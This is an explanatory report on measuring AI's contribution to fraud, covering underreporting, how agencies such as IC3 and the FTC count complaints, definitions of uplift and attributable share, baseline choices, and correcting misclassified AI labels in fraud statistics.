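# Measuring how much AI adds to fraud and other misuse when most victims never report

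## How fraud is counted and why most victims stay silent

Fraud is using deception to obtain money or something else of value. It is AI-assisted when the offender used an artificial intelligence system for some part of the work, such as writing a message or imitating a voice. Police forces, regulators and banks have long published figures for fraud, and some agencies now publish figures for AI-assisted fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints from the American public as "AI Related". IC3 is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, a website where anyone can report a crime involving the internet.

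A published fraud total could count crimes, victims, people who complained, or people who complained and happened to mention AI. One of these counts can be many times larger than another, so the total alone doesn't show how much harm AI has done.

Offenders use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write fluent scam emails and texts, sometimes in the style of a company's chief executive. They use voice-cloning tools to imitate a particular person, often a relative who supposedly needs money urgently. Video generators let them fake celebrity endorsements of investments, and other tools forge documents such as invoices and identity cards. Offenders can also have chatbots carry on the conversation, which lets one person keep up thousands of exchanges that each look personal to the recipient.

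Individual cases of these crimes are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are and how much damage they do remain limited. Most of the evidence comes from databases of individual cases, and few measurements cover a whole population.

From here on, an *incident* is one crime against one victim, whether or not anyone learns of it. A *report* is an incident that the victim or someone else has disclosed to a police force, agency, bank or platform that keeps a record. Criminologists call the incidents missing from official records the *dark figure*.

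### From a crime to a statistic

Ruth Ames, a hypothetical fraud victim, is a retired bookkeeper in Ohio. She gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson and says he has crashed a car and needs $1,900 for bail. She sends the money through a payment app.

The fraud against Ruth can be counted only after she notices that she has lost something. She notices that evening, when she rings her grandson and learns that he spent the day at work. Other victims take far longer. In the cryptocurrency schemes that the FBI describes, offenders show victims a fake trading platform with fake profits, and victims discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw money. Someone who gives to a charity that does not exist may never find out.

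A victim also has to see the loss as a crime. That is easy for Ruth, but harder for someone who paid for a worthless training course and thinks of it as a bad purchase.

Next Ruth has to decide to tell someone, which many people never do, and then choose whom. *Consumer Protection* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, lists eight federal agencies that take complaints about scams. She could also go to her local police, her state's attorney general, the payment company or the helpline of AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Each choice puts her case in a different set of records. If she tells only the payment company and it refunds her, public authorities may never hear of the case.

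A fraud reported to an authority is not always recorded as a crime. In *Making the most of cybercrime and fraud crime report data*, Correia examined this step using about 29,000 Welsh cases from 2014 to 2020, reported to Action Fraud, the United Kingdom's national reporting centre at the time. Under the recording rules there, a report becomes a crime if what the victim describes is a crime in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. A report that falls short gets no crime number. To prevent double counting, the rules also allow only one crime per victim, and in a fraud with many victims this can turn a person's report into a "crime related incident" or keep it out of the record.

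In the United States, even if Ruth goes to her local police, her case enters the national figures only if the department sends its data to the FBI. About a third of US law enforcement agencies did not send theirs in 2022, according to *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), a National Academies expert panel's report on how the country should define and count cybercrime.

The last step is classification. Suppose Ruth fills in the IC3 form. Her complaint can have only one crime type, and a scam involving a fake grandchild goes under "confidence/romance", along with romance scams. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would most likely count the same story as an imposter scam. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. Ruth's doesn't, because she wrote only that she heard her grandson's voice. She has no way to know whether a computer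 produced it or a human mimicked him on a bad line.

The losses at each stage of this path multiply. If four in five cases got through each of the six stages (an invented rate, and probably a generous one), 1,000 incidents would leave 1,000 × 0.8⁶, or about 262, in the final table. If one in ten of those complainants mentioned AI, the table would show 26 AI cases. If a run of newspaper stories about voice cloning then led two in ten to mention AI, the table would show 52, even though offenders had done nothing new.

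### Why victims say nothing

The count probably loses the most cases at the step on Ruth's path where the victim decides whether to report the crime. GAO cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that only 15 per cent of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the department's statistical arm, has asked victims who did not report why they stayed silent, and the National Academies reproduce the answers that its interviewers could tick for fraud in 2017 and identity theft in 2021. The listed reasons include not knowing that the crime could be reported or whom to contact, having lost little or recovered most of the loss, and thinking that a report would do no good because the victim had found out too late or had no useful information about the offender. They also include shame, not wanting contact with the police, and not wanting to get an offender the victim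 knew into trouble.

Correia cites 2017 survey results for England and Wales in which 66 per cent of the fraud victims who had not gone to Action Fraud had never heard of it. Another 10 per cent assumed that some other authority had passed the case on, and about 8 per cent thought the matter too minor or not worth the effort. Shame ranked below the two most common answers, though a person too embarrassed to tell the police may not be frank with an interviewer either. Shame deters more victims in some crimes than in others. In sextortion, where an offender threatens to publish intimate pictures, shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from asking for help, according to the FBI.

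Refunds make some kinds of fraud less likely to be reported than others. A person whose card number was stolen often gets the money back from the card company and sees no reason to report the theft to anyone else. Ruth authorised her payment herself, and GAO explains that US banks generally have no duty under federal law to reimburse a customer who was tricked into paying. So she has more reason to complain to an authority, if she can find one. People are also more likely to report bigger losses. An agency's files are therefore unlikely to be a fair sample of all incidents, and the average loss among people who complain is a poor guide to the average among those who do not.

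Companies have their own reasons for not reporting crimes against them. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed businesses about computer crime in 2005, the possible reasons included fear of bad publicity, of losing the confidence of customers and investors, of disclosing something that might help competitors, and of police seizing equipment as evidence. Most firms that had suffered an attack did not report it to law enforcement. Only 23 per cent of the businesses approached took part, and the bureau has never repeated the survey, so the National Academies had no newer official survey of that kind to draw on. Household surveys leave firms out, so they miss AI fraud such as using a cloned executive to order a transfer.

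### What each source records

IC3 is the best-known source in the United States. It received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The complaints cover harassment and threats as well as fraud. The form no longer has a menu of scam types. FBI officials told GAO that when it did, people mostly picked the wrong one. Analysts now read the complainant's account to assign a type and adjust the reported loss, which some people overstate by mistake or exaggerate in the hope of faster attention. Some people also file twice. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but warns that duplicate complaints may remain.

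The FTC runs a larger database, Consumer Sentinel. It combines the agency's own complaints with those from 46 contributors, including the FBI and the non-profit Better Business Bureau. In 2024 it received 2.6 million fraud reports, with losses of more than $12.5 billion. Some contributors don't ask victims how much they lost, so the loss total may be too low even for the cases in the database.

Police records are weaker still. Until 2021 the main national police statistics counted fraud only by arrests, and arrests for online fraud are rare. The FBI's newer system records details of each incident, and two fields might reveal a computer crime. Officers can give the location as "cyberspace" or mark the offender as suspected of using computer equipment. A member of the National Academies panel found that, of 11.2 million incidents in 2022, 121,439 had the cyberspace location and 115,484 had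 the computer mark, but only 34,869 had both. Officers also entered "cyberspace" as the location of rapes and assaults, which the system's specification does not permit. If police departments cannot yet flag computer use consistently, they are unlikely to do better with AI, which leaves fewer traces that a victim or an officer would recognise.

Banks see payments that victims never report. When a transaction looks criminal, a US bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. For 2021, these reports covered $566 billion, of which $200 billion involved impersonation, a category that includes romance scams and people posing as officials. Losses reported to IC3 that year totaled $6.9 billion. The gap between the bank and IC3 figures does not measure unreported fraud, because the bank figure contains duplicates and counts all sums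 that looked suspicious, not just money that victims lost.

Surveys ask a sample of the population what happened to them, whether or not they reported it. By late 2024, the Bureau of Justice Statistics had run a dedicated fraud survey only once, in the last months of 2017. It covered seven types of fraud, counted only cases in which the victim lost money, and put the share of adults affected within a year at 1.2 per cent, which looks low beside other estimates. The interviewers did not ask directly how the offender had carried out the fraud, so even accurate answers would have revealed little about the technology involved.

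### Why the figures do not add up

GAO asked three agencies how many scam complaints they received in 2023. The FBI reported 589,355, with losses of $10.55 billion, and the FTC reported about 280,000, with losses of $7.8 billion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles complaints about financial products, reported 3,210. It gave no loss figure because its complaint form has no field for losses.

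The counts add up to about 870,000, but this is not a meaningful total. The FTC counted only three categories of fraud that often involve a bank transfer to a scammer. The CFPB counted only likely scams on payment apps, which it identified with a text-analysis model. Some complaints appear twice because the FBI sends many of its own to the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database. Simply subtracting the FBI's complaints would not fix this, because the bureau does not share those filed on behalf of a business or those it refers to a field office.

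The agencies also define scams differently. The FBI generally calls it a scam when the offender persuades the victim to pay or hand over information, and fraud when the offender acts without the victim's authority. The FTC treats the two words as synonyms and does not track whether the victim authorized the payment. A working group convened by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed a definition that includes failed attempts, whereas the 2017 fraud survey left out attempts that cost the victim nothing. A phishing email that the recipient deletes would therefore count under the working group's definition but not in the survey.

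Even with a shared definition, the categories would not match. The National Academies found no apparent structure in IC3's list of crime types, which also changes slightly from year to year. Some entries name a technique (phishing), some a pretext (a lottery win) and some a result (a data breach), yet each complaint gets only one. Consumer Sentinel sorts fraud by the good or service at issue. AI doesn't fit either scheme because offenders can use it in almost any type of fraud. The FBI therefore treats AI as a "descriptor", a tag that its staff can add after choosing a crime type.

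GAO recommended in 2025 that the three agencies agree on a definition and produce a single estimate that allows for unreported cases. The FBI disagreed with both ideas, and its officials said an estimate would require coordination because each agency records crime types differently. FTC officials said that nobody knows what share of victims report and that the share could vary with the size of the loss, so complaints can't be scaled up by a single factor. Testifying for GAO before a congressional committee in March, Bagdoyan (2026, *Consumer Protection*) reported that the government still had neither the definition nor the estimate. The CFPB had decided to wait to see what the other two agencies did.

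## What uplift means

If every victim reported and the FBI tagged every complaint correctly, its AI total would be an exact count of the crimes in which an offender used AI. It would still not show how much harm AI had added, because some of those crimes would have happened anyway. The person who called Ruth Ames may have used a voice-cloning program, but callers were pretending to be grandsons long before such programs existed, and some grandparents paid. Whether AI cost Ruth her $1,900 depends on what this caller would have done without it.

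### Harm with AI and harm without it

*Uplift* is the harm that occurs with AI available (L1) minus the harm that would have occurred in the same place and period without it, all else equal (L0). The ratio L1/L0 is the *relative uplift*, and a ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. Dividing the uplift by L1 gives the *attributable share*, the fraction of all harm that would not have occurred without AI. If people lose $100 million to fraud in a year and would have lost $92 million without AI, the uplift is $8 million, the relative uplift is about 1.09 and the attributable share is 8 per cent.

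Nobody can observe L0, because each year happens only once, with AI in it. Any figure for uplift therefore relies on an estimate of L0. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how much lung cancer smoking causes. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) defines the share of disease due to a risk factor as the actual cases minus the cases there would have been without it, divided by the actual cases. Attributable share is the same fraction, with fraud losses in place of cases.

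Other writers use "uplift" for different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses. The research organisation RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next. Neither is a measure of harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a trial with 57 novices in which AI raised accuracy 4.16-fold. That ratio measures performance on a set of tasks, and a similar improvement in a fraudster's emails would not necessarily increase the amount stolen by the same factor.

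Tests of what a model can do are even less direct evidence of harm. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. The models refused or offered only generic material in 88.5 per cent of responses. The team compared the information in each answer with what experts thought a web search would find, and acknowledges that it ran no actual searches. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that carried out the work, concludes in its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, that text models give "limited operational uplift" for fraud. That seems a fair reading of how the 14 models, the newest from 2025, answered preset questions about running a fraud, but the tests did not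 measure how much money offenders make with AI. Much of what offenders want from a chatbot, such as a friendly message in good Portuguese, looks innocent and requires no criminal knowledge.

Growth in fraud differs from uplift because it compares this year with last year. Suppose losses rise from 80 to 100, but would have risen to 92 without AI because more people bank online. Growth is 20 and uplift is 8. Uplift can also be positive while fraud falls. If losses drop from 100 to 90 but would have dropped to 84 without AI, uplift is 6.

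### Attempts, success and loss

Fraud losses equal the number of attempts multiplied by the fraction that succeed and the victim's average loss per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same breakdown for cyberattacks, but splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. It estimates every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, then again for attackers who do.

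Here is an invented gang's month under both conditions.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 16,000 | 20,000 | 1.25 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 0.25% | 1.25 |
| Victims | 32 | 50 | 1.56 |
| Average loss | $2,000 | $1,600 | 0.8 |
| Total loss | $64,000 | $80,000 | 1.25 |

The relative uplift is the product of the ratios for contacts, success and average loss: 1.25 × 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.25. The average loss falls because the gang now reaches people with less money. AI has increased total losses by 25 per cent but the number of victims by 56 per cent, so an uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which harm it measures.

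AI can raise the number of fraud attempts by letting each worker reach more people. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked there. Workers befriend strangers by text for weeks before a senior colleague steers the victim into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent did the messaging. Some compounds have begun trials in which one worker uses AI to keep up several conversations at once. Workers also use ChatGPT to write in languages they do not speak, so they can approach more people.

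AI could raise or lower the success rate. Fluent messages and face-swapped video calls make a false identity more believable, but people who receive ten such messages a week may stop answering any of them. Loss per success could rise if AI helps offenders find richer targets or hold a victim's trust for longer. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues describe, though, senior staff still handle the final step of extracting money themselves, so AI probably has little direct effect on that step for now.

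Murray and colleagues name two of these ratios. *Volume uplift* is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it, and *efficacy uplift* is the same ratio for the probability of success. Of their nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs had the largest estimated increase in harm with the AI of late 2025. Two scenarios, top-level state espionage and ransomware against large firms, had an estimated decrease. These results are weak evidence about the real world because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and a language model simulating experts produced the other estimates. Where both made estimates, the humans' figure for the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative. For measuring fraud, their breakdown is more useful than their numbers.

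### From involvement to attributable share

Suppose a country loses 100 units to fraud in a year, and offenders used AI somewhere in the crimes behind 40 of them, so AI involvement is 40 per cent. Suppose also that AI raised the yield of those operations by 25 per cent, as it did for the gang in the table. Without AI, the operations would have taken 40 ÷ 1.25 = 32 units. The other 60 units stay the same, so L0 is 92 and the uplift is 8 units. The attributable share is therefore 8 per cent, well below the 40 per cent involvement figure. Calculating the uplift as 25 per cent of 40 would give 10 units, which is too high because the 40 already includes the increase.

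The general formula, which Ferguson and colleagues credit to Miettinen, is

attributable share = p × (R − 1)/R

where p is the share of losses that involve AI and R is the factor by which AI multiplied the yield of the operations that used it. Here it gives 0.4 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.08. If AI had no effect on yield, the share would be zero. If AI doubled the yield, the share would be 20 per cent, and if it multiplied the yield by ten, 36 per cent. An involvement figure of 40 per cent is compatible with all of these.

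R has to be the effect that AI caused, and comparing offenders who use AI with offenders who do not is a poor way to estimate it. If 30 of the country's 100 gangs use AI and take 40 units between them, while the other 70 take 60, the average AI-using gang takes 1.56 times as much as the average gang without AI. Putting 1.56 into the formula gives an attributable share of about 14 per cent, when the true figure is 8 per cent. The estimate is too high because the AI-using gangs were already bigger and better organised, and would have taken more than the others even without AI. Epidemiologists call this *confounding*.

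It matters just as much that p is a share of losses. In this example 30 per cent of gangs use AI, but their crimes cause 40 per cent of the harm. Ferguson and colleagues illustrate the error with a made-up population in which high blood pressure causes 20 per cent of the cases of a disease. A common shortcut uses the share of the whole population with high blood pressure instead of the share among the sick, and gives 18.4 per cent. The gap is modest there, but it grows as confounding gets worse.

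The calculation also assumes that AI leaves the other 60 units alone, which some of the cases below call into question.

### Translators, newcomers and other hard cases

A scammer who uses a chatbot to write to Brazilians in Portuguese might have been able to hire a translator for $500 a month instead. If the scam brings in $5,000 a month, the translator would have been worth hiring and the Brazilians would have lost the same $5,000, so the uplift is zero even though AI wrote every message. If the scam brings in only $300 a month, a translator would not have been worth the fee, so the whole $300 is uplift. Workers in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied use ChatGPT for Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Measuring the uplift from this would require knowing which of these languages the compounds already worked in, and how well.

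A gang may also use AI to switch to different victims without taking much more in total. Criminologists call a shift of crime from one target, place or method to another *displacement*. Suppose a gang with a fixed number of staff used to take 40 units from British victims, and with AI translation takes 22 from Britain and 22 from Brazil. A study of Brazil alone would find that AI had added 22 units, and a study of Britain alone would find that it had prevented 18, but the total rose from 40 to 44, so the uplift is 4. Similarly, the cloned voice may be the reason Ruth paid, but if the caller would otherwise have kept calling until another grandparent sent $1,900, AI changed who lost the money but not the total.

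Unlike the scammer with the translator, a newcomer who would never have tried fraud without AI would have taken nothing from victims in a world without it. Everything the newcomer takes therefore counts as uplift, minus whatever established gangs would have taken from the same victims. Many such newcomers could produce a lot of uplift even if AI did nothing for experienced offenders.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides some evidence on whether such a wave has come. Hughes and colleagues studied discussions in a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found little sign that AI had lowered the skill barrier. AI mostly replaced the code snippets and reference sheets that skilled people already used, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts. This is better evidence about hacking than about fraud,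 where a newcomer may need no code, and the study did find AI spreading in bot accounts and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also point to saturation, where competition among offenders for limited resources caps how far a scheme can grow.

If a gang uses AI to cut its wage bill but takes the same sums from the same people, its profit rises and the uplift in victims' losses is zero. Losses may still rise later if the gang spends the savings on more attempts, or moves the staff it no longer needs to a telephone scam that uses no AI. In the second case, AI has added losses in crimes that didn't involve AI, so the involvement share is no longer an upper limit on the attributable share.

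Scam compounds also harm their own workers, which a total of victims' losses leaves out. If AI replaced trafficked labour, harm to workers might fall while losses stayed the same. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI per use, so replacing all of it did not yet make financial sense.

### Gross and net uplift

Banks use AI too, to spot and block suspicious payments. *Gross uplift* is the harm that offenders' AI adds when defenders also have AI. *Net uplift* is the difference between the harm in the world as it is and the harm if neither side had AI. The hypothetical losses below show how much the two can differ.

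| | Banks without AI | Banks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders without AI | 105 | 92 |
| Offenders with AI | 120 | 100 |

The bottom right cell is the actual world, with losses of 100. Taking AI away from offenders alone lowers losses to 92, so gross uplift is 8, as in the worked example. Taking it away from everyone raises losses to 105, so net uplift is −5. In this country AI has reduced fraud overall, but offenders' use of it still costs victims 8 units a year. Someone deciding whether to restrict voice-cloning tools needs the gross figure. The net figure shows whether AI as a whole has made fraud worse, and is roughly what a before-and-after comparison of total losses would measure if nothing else had changed.

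Gross uplift itself depends on the defences in place. If the banks had no AI, offenders' AI would add 15 units instead of 8. This is one reason Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask anyone assessing misuse to describe existing defences and consider how defenders will adapt. They note that an email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) similarly examines AI's effects on attack and defence separately before weighing which side gains more.

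### Which world without AI?

"Without AI" can mean several things. Researchers who assess AI models usually discuss the choice of baseline in terms of *marginal risk*, the difference in risk relative to that baseline. Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea to open models, whose files anyone can download and run. They ask how much risk these models add beyond older technology such as web search, or beyond closed models, which the developer keeps on its own servers. They checked seven studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. One of the six was a 2023 study in which Hazell used language models to write phishing messages aimed at more than 600 members of the British Parliament. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence in it that open models added to existing risk. They did not consider the incomplete studies necessarily flawed, only insufficient to show added risk.

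For the same losses of 100 units, different baselines might give uplifts like these (again invented):

| What offenders would still have | Losses in that world | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all, not even machine translation | 88 | 12 |
| Search engines and other tools from before chatbots | 92 | 8 |
| Open models only | 97 | 3 |
| Last year's models | 98 | 2 |

Each of the four uplifts is the right measure for a different question. The second row best fits the harm that chatbots, voice cloning and similar tools have added to fraud, and the worked example uses it. The last two suit a developer or regulator deciding about a particular model. Analysts should also state how long offenders have had to adjust. If AI vanished tomorrow, gangs that had dismissed their translators would struggle for some months, and losses might dip below what they would have been had AI never appeared.

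Trials come closest to measuring uplift against the search-engine baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends comparing people who have web search and other ordinary tools with people who also have AI, and testing the AI alone as well. Without web search in the first group, a trial would overstate how much AI helps. But this baseline is getting harder to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants in the group without AI can use commercial chatbots after hours. If a third of that group does so and benefits as much as the group given AI, the trial will measure a true effect of 24 points as 16.

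The last row of the table is the most disputed. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI reason that when a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, keeping their own safeguards strict does little to reduce total risk. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely verify a rival's safeguards, and that small increases in risk can build up unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the same concern about any baseline that already includes AI. For example, if each generation of models adds a further 3 per cent to fraud losses, no single release looks alarming, but after five generations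 losses are 16 per cent higher than they would have been without those models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have no common baseline, so their statements about added risk are hard to compare and even harder to add up.

### "AI is in many scams, so AI causes many losses"

Written out in full, this argument has three premises:

1. Offenders use AI in many scams.
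2. Scams that involve AI account for a large share of losses.
3. Without AI, the losses in those scams would not have happened.

If all three were true, AI would cause a large share of losses. The first is plausible. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily in their operations. However, they came from one branch of fraud, and it is difficult to decide whether AI played a part in an individual case. The second may also be true, but it does not follow from the first, because a thousand AI-written texts that take $50 each do less damage than one fake investment that takes $100,000.

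Only the third premise fails. People seldom state it, and it holds only for losses like those from the newcomer or the scam too small to justify paying a translator. In the worked example, it is false for 32 of the 40 units. Replacing it with an estimate of how much AI raised the yield of the scams that used it would fix the argument. The result would then be a number, which may be large or small.

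The opposite argument, that AI adds little because scammers did all this before, also depends on that estimate. Even a small share can be a lot of money, since 8 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 for 2025 would be about $1.7 billion.

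## Deciding whether AI was involved

The formula for the attributable share starts with p, the share of losses in which offenders used AI. Whoever estimates p has to sort losses by whether AI was involved, and will misclassify some. Ruth Ames did not mention AI in her complaint, so if her caller used a cloned voice, the FBI's AI count is missing a true case. Another grandparent might blame AI for a call in which a young man mumbled on a bad line, which would add a false case.

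Two rates describe these errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of true AI cases that get the label, and *specificity* is the share of non-AI cases that don't. Low sensitivity makes p look too small, and low specificity makes it look too big. When true AI cases are rare, p can look much too big even with a specificity of 95 per cent.

### The FBI's first AI figures

The FBI introduced its AI label in the figures for 2025, so there are no labelled figures from earlier years for comparison. The 22,364 labelled complaints were 2.2 per cent of all complaints to IC3, and their losses of $893 million were 4.3 per cent of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. The table compares the labelled cases with all cases IC3 received in some of the larger categories. In business email compromise, the offender poses as, say, an executive or a supplier to get a company to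 transfer money.

| Crime type | AI-labelled complaints | Share of complaints | AI-labelled losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
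| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

Surprisingly few complaints about business email compromise mention AI, only about one in 180, even though the FBI describes chatbots being used to write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name. This is probably because nothing in a well-written email suggests that AI wrote it, whereas many people have heard of fake celebrity videos that promote investments. The table may therefore reflect which uses of AI victims notice as much as which uses offenders prefer.

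The label depends on what the complainant wrote, and a complaint can mention AI when the offender never used it. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" will mention AI even if the people behind it wrote every message by hand. So will someone who asked a chatbot whether the website was genuine. The number of such cases in the $632 million depends on how strictly the FBI's analysts apply the label.

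The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". This is probably true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would be the same if offenders had used no AI in the rest of those scams.

Some news coverage treated the label as more certain than it is. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, though a complaint can get the label without confirmation. SecureWorld, a security news site, wrote in *FBI* (2026) that the $893 million was "a floor, not a ceiling". Among the complaints IC3 received, that is true only if the unlabelled AI losses are at least as large as the losses labelled by mistake.

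### Can people tell?

Complaints are a decent guide to whether AI was involved only if people can reliably tell when a voice or face is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested this for voices, using recordings of 220 Americans and a clone of each voice from ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In the test, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them clones, and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

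Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers had not told them that some voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said they were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely made that mistake with recordings of two different people (the median listener did so for 11 per cent of pairs), even though the researchers had chosen pairs with similar voices. The listeners did not know any of the speakers, so the test does not show how well a clone would fool someone who knows the voice, as Ruth knows her grandson's.

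Earlier experiments summarised by Barrington and colleagues found accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent. Those studies used less advanced clones and differed in other ways, so the drop only weakly suggests that the task is getting harder. If it is, the share of complaints that mention AI could stay flat while offenders' use of it grows. Listeners also did better with longer clips, and the clips in this study lasted five seconds on average. A real scam call gives the victim more speech to judge, but the victim hears it over a telephone line and under pressure.

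For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the openings of four scam calls, about a bank account, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize, and had two hired speakers and two synthetic voices deliver each in a calm and an urgent version. The 22 participants classified only 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly, often with moderate or high confidence. For six of the eight synthetic clips, a majority thought the voice was human, and for five of the eight human clips, a majority thought it was AI.

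The study had too few participants, and only two human voices, to treat the below-chance score as a general finding. The researchers had also written the "uhs" and pauses into the scripts, and a person reading someone else's hesitations can easily sound artificial. The direction of the errors is more informative than the score. Participants said they listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the synthetic clips had these too. People who rely on such signs will miss AI and also mistake real speakers for AI.

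Faces are even harder to judge. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated head shots from photographs. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) describes a "hyperrealism effect", in which people judge AI faces to be human more often than they do real faces, but reports no such effect for cloned voices. Results for video vary more. Some studies found that viewers did only slightly better than chance, while a large study of fabricated political speeches found accuracy of 80 per cent or more, perhaps because most viewers know how the politicians normally talk.

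None of these rates carries over directly to fraud complaints. Asking people in a study whether a voice or face is real alerts them that it might be fake, but nobody asks victims this during the call. Complainants write afterwards, when they can judge with hindsight. Once Ruth learns that her grandson was at work all day, she may infer from that and a newspaper story that the voice was cloned, regardless of how it sounded. Others suspect AI but don't mention it because they are describing where the money went.

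### Correcting the labelled share

If the two error rates were known, simple algebra would recover the true share. Take $1,000 in losses, of which $150 involved AI. If victims recognise AI in half of those losses, $75 gets the label. If they also wrongly blame AI in 2 per cent of the other $850, another $17 does. The labelled share is then 9.2 per cent and the true share 15 per cent. In general,

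labelled share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table applies it to the $8.6 billion of investment fraud, of which 7.3 per cent carries the AI label. The error rates are assumptions because nobody has measured them for IC3 complaints.

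| AI losses that get the label | Other losses wrongly labelled | True AI share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 73% | $6.3bn |
| 10% | 2% | 66% | $5.7bn |
| 50% | 0% | 15% | $1.3bn |
| 50% | 2% | 11% | $1.0bn |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | $0.4bn |

The same complaints could mean that AI was involved in a twentieth of investment fraud or in nearly three quarters of it. In the last row, the true amount is less than the $632 million labelled as involving AI, so the labelled sum is not a minimum in that case. If the false-label rate reached 7.3 per cent, the true AI share would be zero.

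The listening experiments can't fill in the missing rates. With the 60.8 and 67.4 per cent that Barrington and colleagues measured, the formula gives a true share of −90 per cent. People who mistook a third of human voices for AI would label about a third of complaints as AI even if no offender had used it, but complainants label only 7.3 per cent that way. Complainants evidently mention AI far less readily than participants in an experiment select it as an answer.

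Some evidence suggests that the top rows are closer to the truth, at least if involvement is defined broadly. Cryptocurrency schemes made up $7.2 billion of the investment losses, and the FBI attributes these schemes largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia. Insiders from that trade told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day. If AI played some part in all of the cryptocurrency cases, the true share would be at least 84 per cent, and the label would cover at most 9 per cent of AI losses. But this definition would count a case even if a worker had only once used a chatbot to translate a greeting.

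Because the table is in dollars, its error rates have to be shares of dollars. The average loss in an AI-labelled investment complaint was about $145,000, compared with $117,000 in the others. AI may help offenders take more. People who have lost more may also write longer accounts and try harder to find out how it happened, in which case AI use would be labelled more often in large losses than in small ones. A sensitivity measured by counting complaints would then be too low for correcting a loss total.

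Scaling losses up for unreported crime does not fix any of this. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's $893 million, and the group's $148 billion for all online crime is about seven times the FBI's total. The AI figure therefore looks like the labelled losses multiplied by a general factor for non-reporting, with all the errors in the label multiplied too. (That the first row of the table also comes to $6.3 billion is a coincidence.)

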